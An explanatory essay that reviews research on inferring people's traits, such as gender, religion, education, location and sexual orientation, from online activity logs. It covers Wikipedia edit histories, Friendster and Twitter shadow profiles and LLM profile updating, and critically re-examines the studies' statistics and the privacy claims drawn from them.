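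Wang and colleagues tested whether the running profile helped by comparing models that kept it with models that were given only the newest batch. For DeepSeek-v3.2 and MiniMax-M2.5, the advantage of keeping the profile grew from the second step onwards. Gemini 3 Flash did about as well without it. A growing advantage doesn't necessarily mean that accuracy rose, because the version without a profile could have become less accurate.

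More frequent updates generally helped. With the smallest batches, DeepSeek-v3.2 found 48% of the correct tags, compared with 39% when it read the whole history at once. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 53% and 50%. Since Gemini gained nothing from its profile in the other test, accumulated memory probably explains only part of the benefit.

The main experiments do not follow a wrong guess from one profile to the next, so they don't show whether early errors persist. Models did keep some dropped interests in the profile, but those interests had once been real. There is still reason to suspect that errors could last. Under Bayes' rule, a weak early clue moves the odds only slightly, and later posts can easily outweigh it. A written profile may turn the same clue into a flat statement such as "is religious", without recording how weak the evidence was, and the model can no longer reread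 the original post. A direct test would insert a false statement into an early profile and count how many batches the model took to remove it.

Interests also change more readily than traits such as religion. To score well on this benchmark, a model must stop predicting a hobby soon after the user drops it, but a model that infers religion should usually keep using an old clue, even if the user has not mentioned the subject for months. The benchmark scores therefore don't measure how accurately these models would infer religion or gender. Interests can still be evidence of such traits. Volkova, Bachrach and Van Durme (2016) inferred Twitter users' interests from the accounts they followed, and used them to predict perceived gender, age and education.

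### When old posts go out of date

The updating rule treats the trait as fixed, so a tweet from ten years ago counts as much as one from this morning. That is reasonable for a person's place of birth but risky for the politics of someone who may have switched parties. An observer can allow for change by shrinking the accumulated evidence a little before she adds each new post. On the logarithmic scale, with d slightly below 1:

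new log odds = d × old log odds + log of the post's evidence ratio

If d is 0.99, a post loses half its weight after 69 more posts. The discount also limits what a long log can reveal. If posts point the right way 55% of the time, the log odds settle at around 2, a probability of about 88%, however long the person keeps posting. Without the discount, which allows for people changing their minds, the model would move towards certainty about people whose views stay the same.

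The link between words and traits also changes over time. Volkova and colleagues list "vote2012" among the political terms that Democrats in their data used often. A model trained in 2012 can still use that tag when it appears in an old tweet, but tweets about a later election won't contain it, so old posts may be better evidence for an outdated model. The list also includes "faith4liberty" and "constitutionally", neither of which sounds especially Democratic, so the model may have learned the habits of a few accounts or the arguments of one autumn. Preoţiuc-Pietro (2014) observes in *Temporal models of streaming social media data* that text models usually ignored how online behaviour depends on events, or assumed that it changed smoothly.

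One remedy is to keep training the model as posts arrive. Volkova and Van Durme (2015), in *Online Bayesian Models for Personal Analytics in Social Media*, combined Bayes' rule with two ways of doing this. The first is incremental bootstrapping, which generally means that a model adds its own confident guesses to its training data. This needs few new labels, but a wrong guess about one user can distort guesses about others. The second is active learning, in which the model selects examples for people (here, crowd workers) to label. Their labels can correct wrong guesses, but the observer has to keep paying for them.

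Old posts also stay useful for longer when the trait is broad. Wang and colleagues found that users' specific tags changed far more than their general topics. Someone may tag a different café every week but stay interested in coffee for years. Marengo and Settanni's results for personality are consistent with this, since most of the correlations with dated Likes stayed about the same over a decade.

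## Wikipedia edits: predicting gender, education and religion over six years

An edit to Wikipedia is usually less personal than a Like or a tweet. Editors correct dates, add sources and undo vandalism, and they are supposed to keep their opinions out of the articles. Rizoiu and colleagues chose the site partly because its records look harmless. Wikipedia also keeps the date and username for every edit since 2001, so the researchers could measure how well an observer would have guessed editors' traits in early 2007 and every three months after that until July 2013.

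They did not look at the wording of any edit. Their data recorded only who edited which page, and when.

### From edit histories to counts

The full data set contains 188,805,088 edits by 117,523 registered editors to about 22 million pages, or roughly 1,600 edits per editor. Every editor had put at least one personal label on their user page, such as a badge or category for a profession, country or religion.

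The researchers predicted three traits, using gender labels for 6,936 editors, education labels (undergraduate, graduate or PhD) for 9,224, and religion labels (atheist, Christian, Jewish or Muslim) for 7,685. Some editors may have declared more than one trait, so the predictions covered at most about a fifth of the 117,523 editors.

The basic version of the model used six counts, one for each kind of page:

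| Count | Edits it includes |
| --- | --- |
| Content | Articles |
| Article talk | Discussions about articles |
| User pages | The editor's own profile page or someone else's |
| User talk | Messages to other editors |
| Community | Help desk, discussion boards and project pages |
| Infrastructure | Templates, categories and portals |

An extended version also counted edits by topic. Wikipedia files each article under categories, which belong to broader categories and eventually to top-level topics such as History or Health. The researchers followed these links upwards from each edited page and added one to the count for every topic they reached. An edit to an article on an Ottoman mosque might count towards Arts, Belief and History at once. Rizoiu and colleagues say there are 26 topics but list only 23.

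The predictions start in 2007 because there were too few labelled editors before then. Each new data set added three months of activity to the previous one. Editors entered with their first edit and stayed in the data after they stopped editing. The model received a separate set of counts for each quarter, so by mid-2013 the six basic counts had become about 150 numbers per editor. Running totals gave less accurate predictions than these separate counts.

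A count of zero is ambiguous, because the editor may have taken a break or may not have joined yet. The researchers therefore added a flag to each count, set to 1 for quarters before the editor joined and 0 afterwards. Here are the article edits of three invented editors:

| Editor | Early 2007 | Spring 2007 | Summer 2007 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edits regularly | 40 (flag 0) | 35 (flag 0) | 52 (flag 0) |
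| Takes a long break | 40 (flag 0) | 0 (flag 0) | 0 (flag 0) |
| Joins in the summer | 0 (flag 1) | 0 (flag 1) | 12 (flag 0) |

The model was a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which charges a price for every weight. Training looks for the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

−Σ log P(true label) + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The first part is small when the model gives high probabilities to the editors' true labels. The second part grows with the size of the weights, at a rate set by λ. If including a count would reduce the first part by less than its weight would add to the second, its weight becomes exactly zero. This suits the data because an editor's article edits in one quarter often resemble those in the next, and the model can ignore near-copies. The researchers also tried a penalty on squared weights, which shrinks weights but rarely removes them, and it did worse.

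The researchers trained a separate model for every class and every quarter. The Muslim model, for example, separated Muslims from editors who had declared one of the other three religious labels. They used two thirds of the labelled editors for training and one third for testing, with the same share of each class in both sets. They repeated this with new random splits (the paper gives the number as 10 in one place and 20 in others) and averaged the results. They tried no other type of classifier because they wanted to study how accuracy changed over time, not maximize it.

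### How the groups differed

On average, 59% of men's edits were to articles, compared with 48% of women's. Edits to user pages made up 35% of women's activity and less than 25% of men's. Women edited relatively more in Health, Arts, History and Language, and men in Mathematics, Business and Geography.

Undergraduates edited articles less and user pages more than people with degrees did. Editors with PhDs were more active in Science, Mathematics and Technology. Muslims edited more in Belief, Language and Law, while atheists edited more in Mathematics, Science and Nature.

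These are average differences, and the groups overlap a lot, with many men writing long messages on user pages and many women writing only articles.

Some of the differences also changed. Women devoted a larger share of their edits to user pages than men did until early 2009, but after that the shares were about the same. A model with a separate count for each quarter can still use an editor's user-page edits from 2007 to predict gender, even if those from 2011 don't help. A running total mixes the useful early edits with the uninformative later ones, which may be why running totals did worse.

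### Accuracy from 2007 to 2013

Rizoiu and colleagues measured accuracy mainly by AUC, which they published in graphs without a table of values. For gender, undergraduate status and Muslim religion, AUC rose roughly in a straight line over the six and a half years, and the line accounted for more than 83% of the variation between quarters in each case. But consecutive data sets contain mostly the same editors and the same history, so neighbouring points tend to move together, and even an accidental drift could look like a steady trend.

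The researchers also tested whether AUC was higher in the last quarter than in the first. The rise was statistically significant for seven of the eight classes. Their p-values, the probability of a difference this large if nothing had really changed, ranged from about 3 in 100 trillion for gender to 0.015 for PhDs. The exception was Jewish editors, with a p-value of 0.11.

These p-values are too small. The test treats the AUCs from the repeated splits as independent measurements, but every split reshuffles the same editors. A researcher could therefore make the p-value as small as she liked by running more splits, without adding any editors. For example, if AUC rises by 0.02 and varies between splits with a standard deviation of 0.02, the p-value would be about 0.04 with 10 splits, 0.003 with 20 and less than one in a billion with 100.

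A rough correction for overlapping splits makes the test statistic about 3.3 times smaller when there are 20 splits and half as many test editors as training editors. With this correction to the published p-values, the rises for gender, undergraduates, Christians and Muslims remain significant at the 5% level, but those for graduates, PhDs and atheists do not. The correction isn't designed for exactly this comparison, so borderline results could fall on either side of that threshold. Overall, the evidence for a rise is good for about half of the classes and fairly weak for the rest.

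Topic counts made the gender predictions more accurate in every quarter but had little effect on the trend. The quarterly AUCs with and without topics had a correlation of 0.973. Rizoiu and colleagues speculate that the growth in privacy loss is a property of the online environment itself and doesn't depend on how an observer describes the data. The correlation only weakly supports that idea, because the model with topics also includes all the basic counts and flags and covers the same editors, so the two sets of AUCs would probably rise together whatever the cause. A more convincing test would compare predictions from the basic counts with predictions from something quite different, such as the wording of the edits or the time of day.

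### High scores for the wrong group

In their introduction, Rizoiu and colleagues describe gender and two of the religions as particularly easy to infer. They report a break-even point of 0.79 for gender, 0.90 for Muslims and 0.91 for Jews. If the last two figures meant what they seem to mean, an observer who had only edit counts could identify 90% of the Muslim editors, and 90% of the people she picked would be Muslim.

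The paper's supplement gives the scores and base rates for all eight classes in the last quarter. The last two columns below, calculated from those base rates, show the F-measure for putting everyone in the class and for putting everyone outside it, regardless of their edits. The paper does not discuss this calculation.

| Class | Base rate | Break-even point | F-measure | F-measure if everyone is in the class | F-measure if everyone is outside it |
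| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 71.9% | 0.791 | 0.840 | 0.836 | 0.439 |
| Undergraduates | 42.0% | 0.535 | 0.605 | 0.592 | 0.734 |
| Graduates | 49.3% | 0.607 | 0.701 | 0.660 | 0.673 |
| PhDs | 8.6% | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.158 | 0.955 |
| Atheists | 32.4% | 0.693 | 0.796 | 0.489 | 0.807 |
| Christians | 45.1% | 0.555 | 0.704 | 0.622 | 0.709 |
| Jews | 10.7% | 0.913 | 0.952 | 0.193 | 0.943 |
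| Muslims | 11.6% | 0.900 | 0.937 | 0.208 | 0.938 |

For all four religions, the reported F-measure is close to the value in the last column. For example, a rule that labels every editor "not Muslim" scores 0.938, and the model scored 0.937. The religion figures therefore seem to measure how well the model finds people *outside* the named group. Since 88.4% of the editors are not Muslim, a random ranking would have a break-even point of about 0.88, only slightly below the model's 0.90. For Jews, the model's break-even point is 0.913, compared with about 0.89 for a random ranking.

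The F-measures for Christians, Jews and Muslims also support this reading, because their standard deviation across the splits was 0.000. A blind rule would produce this result, since its F-measure depends only on the base rate, which the researchers kept the same in every split. A model that could actually distinguish a few hundred Muslims from other editors would do better on some splits than on others.

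For three of the religions, the reported F-measure is slightly lower than the blind rule's, which shouldn't happen because it is the highest the model reached at any threshold. Small differences between the published base rates and those in the test data could explain this. If each F-measure came from labelling everyone "no", the four groups would make up about 34%, 46%, 9% and 12% of the editors. These shares are within two points of the published ones and add up to almost exactly 100%, which would be an odd coincidence if the scores measured something else.

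The same reading also explains why the break-even point for Muslims fell slightly over the years even though the AUC rose. Rizoiu and colleagues suggest that the fall was due to the growing number of self-declared Muslim editors. That growth should have raised a score for finding Muslims, but it would lower a score for finding everyone else, whose share was shrinking.

By a rough estimate, the model is about twice as good as chance at finding Muslim editors, but about three of every four people it flags are not Muslim. In a group of 1,000 editors, 116 are Muslim, and at the break-even point the model also flags 116 people. A score of 0.90 for the other 884 means that it wrongly flags about 88 of them, so only about 28 of the 116 flagged editors are Muslim. Picking 116 people at random would find about 13.

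The same calculation for Jewish editors gives a break-even point of about 0.27, compared with a base rate of 0.11. This estimate is less certain, because using the base rate implied by the F-measure lowers it to about 0.14. For Christians, the model seems to have been barely better than chance, although the rise in AUC was one of the most significant in the study.

The gender score of 0.791 has a similar problem, but the supplement at least states that the base rate is for men. The score for women would be about 0.47, compared with a base rate of 0.28. An observer who flagged 281 of 1,000 editors as women would be right about 131 of them, compared with 79 for a random choice. That is clearly better than guessing, but far from "particularly accurate", as the supplement describes the gender result. The education scores appear to be for the named classes. The PhD score of 0.175 is low, but it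 is twice the base rate, so relative to chance it is about as good as the score for Muslims.

None of this changes the AUC results, because AUC is the same whichever of the two groups counts as having the trait. The rising curves for gender, undergraduates and Muslims are therefore better evidence than the headline scores. Researchers could settle the question with the edit data, which Rizoiu listed for download alongside the paper.

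A table of right and wrong guesses for each group would have avoided the ambiguity. Hinds and Joinson found that many papers on trait inference leave it out and report only a summary score. Brückner, Lemmerich and Strohmaier (2021), in *Inferring Sociodemographic Attributes of Wikipedia Editors*, did publish such tables. They predicted traits from the text on editors' profile pages, using BERT, a language model that turns text into numbers for a classifier. These were the results for the smaller groups:

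| Group | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| PhDs | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Muslims | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Jews | 0.75 | 0.31 |

Profile text can come close to stating a trait, so it should be better evidence than the number of edits to help pages. It would be surprising if a model using six counts per quarter identified 90% of Muslims when one using profile text identified 67%. The two studies can't be compared more closely because their samples and base rates differed. Brückner and colleagues also had trouble with unequal groups. Their gender model was 90% accurate, but 84% of the labelled editors were men, and it mistook half of the women for men.

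### Editors who disclose their traits

Rizoiu and colleagues acknowledge that editors who disclose their traits may care less about privacy than others, or may belong to vocal minorities. Aaron Halfaker, a researcher at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, raised the same objection when they presented the work there. Rizoiu explains in a blog post that this bias could distort the predictions as well as the description of who edits Wikipedia, because a model trained on a visible minority may learn that minority's habits. For example, an editor who displays a religious badge might write about religion far more than a believer who displays nothing.

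The gender labels give some idea of how selective disclosure is. Women made up 28% of the 6,936 editors in the study. Brückner and colleagues later found that about 8.5% of 1.7 million editors with profile pages had disclosed a gender. Women were 16% of that group, and 19% of those who had placed themselves in a public gender category, the kind of label Rizoiu and colleagues used. In the surveys Brückner and colleagues cite, about 85% to 91% of respondents were men.

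A lower share of women would make the predictions less reliable for an outsider. At its break-even point, the gender model correctly identified about 47% of women and wrongly labeled about 21% of men as women. If it had the same error rates in a population with 15% women, only about 28% of the people it labeled as women would be women, compared with 47% in the study. Brückner and colleagues recommend using such predictions only for statistics about large groups, because they would often be wrong about individuals.

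Rizoiu suggests collecting traits through a large survey of editors instead. A survey would reach people who don't display badges, but it would have its own selection bias because editors choose whether to answer. *Exploring the gender gap in the Spanish Wikipedia* mentions concerns that the Foundation's surveys may be biased. The Spanish site also calls editors "Usuario", the masculine word for user, unless they state that they are women, so counting page titles overestimates the number of men.

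The study also does not show that Wikipedia editors can be identified by name from their edits. Rizoiu writes that, as far as he knows, nobody had done this, but he does not rule out that a method designed for the purpose could.

### Did the passage of time cause the rise?

Rizoiu and colleagues conclude that privacy loss grows as the record covers a longer period. Accuracy rose for several traits, but several things besides the length of each editor's log changed between 2007 and 2013. Some of those changes could raise AUC even if the edits had become no more revealing.

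The education labels may be less accurate for the earlier years. Each editor has a single label for the whole period, presumably taken from her user page in 2013 or later. If an editor was an undergraduate in 2007 but had earned a PhD by 2013 and updated her badge, she counts as a PhD holder throughout. If a model correctly recognised her undergraduate habits in 2007, its prediction would count as wrong, and the predictions would seem to improve as her real education came to match the label.

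Neglected badges would have the opposite effect. If an editor put up an undergraduate badge in 2007 and forgot about it, the label would be correct at first and wrong later. It isn't clear which kind of error was more common. Gender and religion change less often than education, so the rise for gender is harder to explain this way.

The education labels may also be loosely defined. The 2013 data included more graduates than undergraduates, but Brückner and colleagues found more than twice as many undergraduates as graduates on the same site. The mix of editors may have changed by then, or the two teams may have classified people with bachelor's degrees differently.

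The joining flags could have a larger effect because they encode when each editor joined, and joining dates can differ between groups. The number of active Christian, Jewish and atheist editors began to fall around 2007, while the number of active Muslim editors kept rising. An editor who joined late may therefore be more likely to be Muslim, regardless of what they edit.

Suppose that 8% of the editors who joined before 2007 are Muslim, and 16% of those who joined later. In the first data set, everyone has already joined, so the flags are identical for all of them, and a model that uses only the flags, and no edit counts, has an AUC of 0.5. By 2013, if half of the editors are newcomers, the same model would have an AUC of about 0.59.

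The date an editor left could contribute in a similar way, because editors who stopped editing stayed in the data with zeros for every later quarter. The number of active women started to fall earlier than that of men, so a long run of zeros may be weak evidence that an editor is a woman. The main decline in editing came after 2007, so this evidence would have accumulated during the study period.

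Joining and leaving dates are part of the public log, so an observer can use them and the privacy loss would be real. But that loss would have little to do with the topics or kinds of page that people edited. The researchers could have measured this effect by training a model on the dates alone. If the dates explain most of the rise, editors would gain little privacy by avoiding topics that reveal their traits.

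The editors in the test set changed too. A person who joined in 2012 had about a year of edits when the study ended, while the full data set covered more than six years. The rising AUC was therefore measured across a mix of editors with long histories, editors with short ones and editors who had already stopped, so it doesn't show how fast accuracy improved for one person as her log grew.

Newcomers also brought new labels, which would have improved the model's guesses about everyone else. This might help explain why AUC kept rising in a roughly straight line, whereas it levelled off in the experiment with random subsets of Likes. Rizoiu and colleagues recognised that newcomers might contribute to the rise, and ran separate tests on a fixed group of editors and on people who had stopped editing.

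## Why prediction improves for people who have left or never joined

A model can get better at guessing someone's traits even if she adds nothing to her log, because other people keep adding to theirs. Rizoiu and colleagues tried to measure this by comparing gender predictions for their fixed group of Wikipedia editors from early 2007 with predictions for a population that also included newcomers.

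For the fixed group, AUC rose at first and then levelled off. With newcomers included, AUC was higher throughout and kept rising. Rizoiu and colleagues attribute the rise in the fixed group to the editors' own growing records, and the gap between the two curves to information from newcomers. They conclude that newcomers contributed more.

### Two curves for two sets of people

The comparison does not isolate the effect of newcomers on predictions about everyone else. The researchers drew each test set from the population they were studying, so newcomers were in the second test set as well as in the training data. If newcomers' gender was easier to guess, AUC would have risen as their share of the test set grew, even if the model had got no better at guessing the gender of anyone from 2007. Differences in when men and women joined could have had the same effect.

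A cleaner test would be to train one model on the 2007 editors alone and another on everyone, then try both on the same held-out editors from 2007. Any difference in the results would come from adding the newcomers' data.

The rise in the fixed group could also easily be due to chance. Its published p-value is about 0.0001, but the rough correction for overlapping splits used in the main results raises it to about 0.2.

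If newcomers have the effect that Rizoiu and colleagues describe, an editor who agreed to a public log in 2007 could not have known how much it would reveal about her, because that would depend partly on how many strangers later joined and put badges on their user pages.

### How much a later trace adds

Rizoiu and colleagues also measured how much each new quarter of edits added to what an observer could already have known. They used entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

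H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here Y is the trait and p(y) is the probability that it takes the value y. Entropy is 0 when the observer knows the trait for certain and 1 bit when the trait splits a group evenly in two. Among the labelled editors, 72% of whom were men, gender had an entropy of about 0.86 bits.

Mutual information is the average reduction in entropy when the observer sees a signal, X:

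I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Information transfer is the reduction from the newest signal, Xₜ, for an observer who has already seen all the earlier ones:

I(Y; Xₜ | X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁) = H(Y | X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁) − H(Y | X₁, …, Xₜ)

Suppose a trait splits a group evenly, and two signals each match it 80% of the time and are independent given the trait. After seeing one signal, an observer is 80% sure of the trait, which reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.72 bits. Either signal alone therefore provides 0.28 bits of information.

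The two signals agree 68% of the time, which leaves the observer 94% sure, with 0.32 bits of uncertainty. In the other 32% of cases they disagree, and she is back to 50% sure, with one bit of uncertainty. Her average uncertainty is 0.54 bits, so the second signal has removed only 0.18 bits. A third signal of the same kind would remove 0.13.

Signals that overlap add even less:

| Second signal | Bits it provides alone | Bits it adds after the first |
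| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent of the first, given the trait | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Copies the first three times out of four | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Always copies the first | 0.28 | 0 |

Edit counts probably resemble the middle row, since people tend to edit similarly from quarter to quarter. Rizoiu and colleagues found that the mutual information between gender and a single quarter's edits stayed almost constant until near the end of the study. Information transfer started high but dropped quickly, to virtually zero in the fixed group. They conclude that later edits reveal as much as early ones but do less harm, because most of what they reveal is already known.

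That pattern makes sense, but the researchers' method may exaggerate the drop. They sorted the edit counts into bins, and the number of possible histories multiplies with each quarter. With ten bins per quarter, for example, there are 10,000 possible histories after one year, more than the 6,936 editors with a gender label. An editor may then have a history that nobody else shares. In that case, a simple estimate treats her gender as fully determined by her edits, even if the edits are random, and later quarters can't add any information. The paper does not give the number of bins or mention a correction for this.

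Information transfer stayed above zero when newcomers were included, which Rizoiu and colleagues take as evidence that newcomers continue to affect privacy. But a newcomer's first edits reveal information about the newcomer, which would keep the average up even if those edits revealed nothing about anyone else.

If most of the privacy loss comes early, an editor who reconsiders after several years can protect little by stopping. Her consent would matter most at the start, when she knows least about what her log will reveal.

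### Editors who stopped before 2008

The most direct evidence that other people's activity matters comes from editors who were active before 2008 and then stopped. Even for them, AUC rose after 2007 for two of the eight classes, undergraduates and Christians, but not for gender or the other five.

The retired editors all have zeros for every later quarter, so those quarters shift all their scores by the same amount. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which this shift doesn't change. Any real improvement must therefore come from a change in how the model weighs activity from before 2008.

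In an invented example, two models score two retired editors, and a higher score means the editor is more likely to be an undergraduate. The earlier model multiplies user-page edits by 0.05 and ignores article edits. The later model multiplies user-page edits by 0.02 and article edits by −0.02.

| Editor | Article edits in 2007 | User-page edits in 2007 | Earlier score | Later score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
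| Undergraduate | 10 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| PhD | 60 | 20 | 1.00 | −0.80 |

The earlier model ranks the two editors in the wrong order and the later model ranks them correctly, although neither person edited Wikipedia in between.

New labelled users can change the model's weights. In a small sample, undergraduates may happen to edit articles as much as everyone else, so the L1 penalty sets the weight on article editing to zero. A few thousand more labels can reveal a difference, and the model then applies the new weight to old logs as well.

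The undergraduate model changed in a similar way. The weights for article edits in the second and third quarters of 2007 started at zero and grew steadily, while those for user-page edits shrank.

Newcomers' contribution to the improvement is less clear. Someone who joined in 2010 has no edits from 2007, so her label provides no direct evidence about how to weigh that year's edits. Rizoiu and colleagues suggest that the model learned from editors who were active both before and after 2008. The number of those editors did not grow, but their histories got longer, and the model had to fit old and new counts together, which could shift the weights on the old counts. Newcomers may have had an indirect effect by changing the size of the penalty, which the researchers chose by cross-validation.

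The paper's introduction suggests that all users continue to lose privacy even after they stop editing. Two of eight classes are weak support for that, especially since the researchers published no significance test for the retired group. The mechanism is still sound, because an editor who stops adding evidence can't control how later models are used to interpret what she already left.

### Friendster and people without an account

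People who have never joined a service leave no log on it, but their friends may supply information about them. A shadow profile is an inferred profile of someone who is not on a service, built from data that its users supplied. The term is also used more loosely for hidden data about users. In 2013, a bug revealed that Facebook had been gathering people's email addresses and phone numbers from other users' contact lists without those people's agreement. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2014) recounts that Facebook officials said this was not a breach of privacy because members had submitted the data voluntarily.

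Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, had already shown that they could deduce a substantial share of the relationships between non-members by combining friendships between members with members' email contacts outside the network. They had to simulate which people had joined, because their samples of Facebook data didn't record how the network had grown.

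Sarigol and colleagues did have the order in which people joined, because they used data from Friendster, which numbered its users in that order. Friendster was a social network that preceded Facebook, and the Internet Archive had saved its public pages before the site closed its social features. The data covered 3.4 million public profiles, mostly American, and 11 million friendships between them. The researchers could therefore treat the earliest members as the network and everyone who joined later as outsiders.

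The trait combined gender and sexual orientation, taken from the boxes users ticked to show whom they wanted to date or have a relationship with. About 40% of the women who ticked such a box counted as bisexual, so the labels may reflect casual box-ticking as much as orientation.

The researchers ran two experiments. The first was about members who had not disclosed their orientation. The researchers hid the profiles of a random share of members and predicted their orientation from their friends, friends of friends, and people one step further away. They varied the share of members who disclosed their orientation between 10% and 90%.

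In the second experiment, the researchers predicted the gender and orientation of people outside the network. They varied the share of people who had joined, and assumed that 50%, 70% or 90% of members had given the network their contact lists. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on data from members and then used it to make predictions about outsiders who appeared in at least one list.

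To score the predictions, Sarigol and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed rate of agreement, Pₐ, with the rate expected by chance, Pₑ:

κ = (Pₐ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Kappa is about 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The researchers fitted a straight line to the kappa values and called its slope the privacy leak factor. A slope of 0.24 means kappa would rise by 0.24 if the share of people who disclosed, or joined, went from none to all.

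| Group | Share of labelled users | Slope as more members disclose | Slope as more people join, with 90% sharing contacts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight men | 47% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Straight women | 23% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Bisexual women | 16% | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Bisexual men | 9% | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Gay men | 4% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Lesbian women | 2% | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Gay men who kept their orientation private lost by far the most privacy when other members disclosed theirs. Lesbian women lost little in either experiment. In the first, up to 60% of the women the model labelled as lesbian were lesbian, but it identified only 2% to 4% of all the lesbian women.

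In the second experiment, much of the increase came from wider coverage. Recall for outsiders rose as the network grew, partly because more of them had a friend in it. Precision rose only slightly, so the prediction about any one person was not much more reliable.

The model's guesses were not very accurate. With 60% of people in the network and 90% of members sharing contacts, it guessed correctly for 52% of outsiders who had at least one friend in the network. Straight men were the largest of the six groups, at about 47%, so labelling everyone a straight man would have been nearly as accurate if outsiders had the same mix. The model did better for outsiders with more friends of friends in the network.

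The "outsiders" in this study all joined Friendster eventually, and the researchers used their later friendship lists in place of members' address books. Some of those friends may have met on the site, in which case no address book would have linked them before they joined. People who never join may also have fewer friends who do.

In 2017 Garcia returned to the Friendster data to predict the relationship status and sexual orientation of people who had not yet joined, using simple methods based on friends' profiles. In the lecture slides *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks*, he reports that predictions improved with the size of the network, with members' tendency to share, and with the product of the two. The product matters because a friendship with an outsider appears in the network's data only if the friend has joined and shares contacts. If half of someone's friends have joined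 and half of those share contacts, the data include a quarter of her friendships. If both proportions rise to 80%, the data include 64%.

Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* reports Garcia's conclusion that people do not fully control their privacy, and his caution that the study does not show that networks actually build such profiles. An outsider in this position has never seen a privacy policy, so she never had a chance to refuse. A member can choose to keep her orientation private, but the first experiment suggests that this choice protects her less as other members disclose more.

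### Locating people before they joined Twitter

Friendster had closed by the time of these studies, and nobody knew which members had shared their contacts. Garcia, Goel and colleagues addressed both problems in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network* (2018). They took a random sample of 1,017 Twitter users and found 68,447 accounts that these users had mentioned at least four times, which they treated as friends. They then predicted where each sampled user lived, using only friends who had joined Twitter before that user.

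They also limited the predictions to friends who had posted from Twitter's iPhone or Android app, assuming that these people had let the app read their phone contacts. More than 78% of the accounts met this condition. Some of those people may not have shared their contacts, so the percentage who did was probably lower.

The method picked the city where most of a person's friends lived. Its median error was 69 km, and it picked the right city for 32% of people. Methods that also use the person's own data typically have errors of 28 to 57 km, so using friends' data alone was nearly as accurate as the weaker of those methods.

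As a baseline, Garcia and colleagues repeated the predictions with random users in place of friends, which gave a median error of 6,309 km. This baseline is very easy to beat because the random users came from all over the world. Guessing the largest city in a person's country would presumably have been much more accurate, although it would require knowing the country.

People with more friends on Twitter were easier to locate. The fitted line implies that the location error is about 29% lower for someone with twice as many friends who share contacts. But individuals varied a lot around that line, and the correlation between number of friends and error was only −0.16.

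The error also fell slightly when the researchers used data from a larger share of friends. But with all the friends it was 72 km, no better than the 69 km from app users alone, so Twitter would have gained little accuracy in the typical case by persuading everyone else to share.

The researchers also tried to predict the content of users' biographies, after converting the text into numbers. The predictions were no better than chance over the whole sample, but they beat chance for people with an above-average number of Twitter friends. Where someone's friends live is good evidence of where she lives, but their biographies reveal much less about how she will describe herself.

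A person who wants to hide her location from Twitter would therefore need many friends to cooperate. If the fitted line held for an individual, persuading one friend in twenty not to share would increase the error in her predicted location by only 2% or 3%. Persuading half of them would increase it by about 40%, to nearly 100 km, and a prediction that close might still identify her region.

The study has the same weakness as the Friendster work, since everyone in the sample later joined. It also took each user's list of friends from her own tweets, which did not exist before she had an account. To make the prediction before she joined, Twitter would have had to find her in other people's address books.

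### What friends' posts reveal

Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, report that a person's social ties alone are enough to achieve 95% of the potential accuracy in predicting the next word in her tweets.

They collected over 30 million tweets by 927 people and the 15 accounts each of them mentioned most. Then they estimated how many bits of uncertainty remain about a person's next word for someone who has read a friend's earlier tweets:

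h = N log₂ M / ΣΛᵢ

N is the number of words the person wrote and M is the number her friend wrote. Λᵢ is the length of the shortest run of words, starting at her i-th word, that had not already appeared in her friend's tweets. If she often repeats long phrases from her friend, the runs are long and h is small. The same formula works with her own earlier tweets in place of her friend's.

A typical person in the sample wrote about 27,000 words and had an entropy of 6.6 bits based on her own tweets. The shortest new run therefore averaged about 2.2 words, so the runs that repeated averaged barely more than one word. Much of what the method detects is the reuse of single words and short phrases.

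The last step converts h into Π, the highest possible chance of predicting the next word correctly. It uses Fano's inequality, where V is the size of the person's vocabulary, about 5,000 words:

h = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(V − 1)

An entropy of 6.6 bits gives a ceiling of about 54%. No method can beat this ceiling using the same text, but the formula does not show that any method can reach it. *Predictability of Complex Systems*, a 2025 review, also presents the result as an upper bound.

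The ceiling was about as high with eight or nine friends' tweets as with the person's own. Bagrow and colleagues then fitted a curve to the results for one to 15 friends and extended it to an unlimited number. They did the same with two sets of strangers' tweets, one from other people's friends and one chosen at random from the same hours as the real friends' tweets.

| Text available to the observer | Highest possible accuracy |
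| --- | --- |
| The person's own earlier tweets | 53% |
| Tweets by unlimited strangers | 51.2% |
| Tweets by unlimited friends | 60.8% |
| Tweets by unlimited friends and the person herself | 64.0% |

The 95% is the ratio of 60.8 to 64.0. By the same calculation, strangers provide 80% of the potential accuracy, because everyone uses common words and many people tweet about the same news. It is more informative to measure the gain over strangers. Friends raise the ceiling by 9.6 points, and adding the person's own tweets brings the total gain to 12.8 points, so friends account for about 75% of it. That is still a large share, but the 95% figure understates how much the person's own data adds.

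The step from words to traits also needs separate evidence. Bagrow and colleagues' measure of predictability gives a word such as "the" as much weight as a word that reveals someone's religion. They argue that a model that predicts someone's words could be used to profile her, for example by checking how likely she is to make certain political statements. The Morning Paper's *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (2018), a commentary on the study, contains no test of its claim that the result should extend to personal information.

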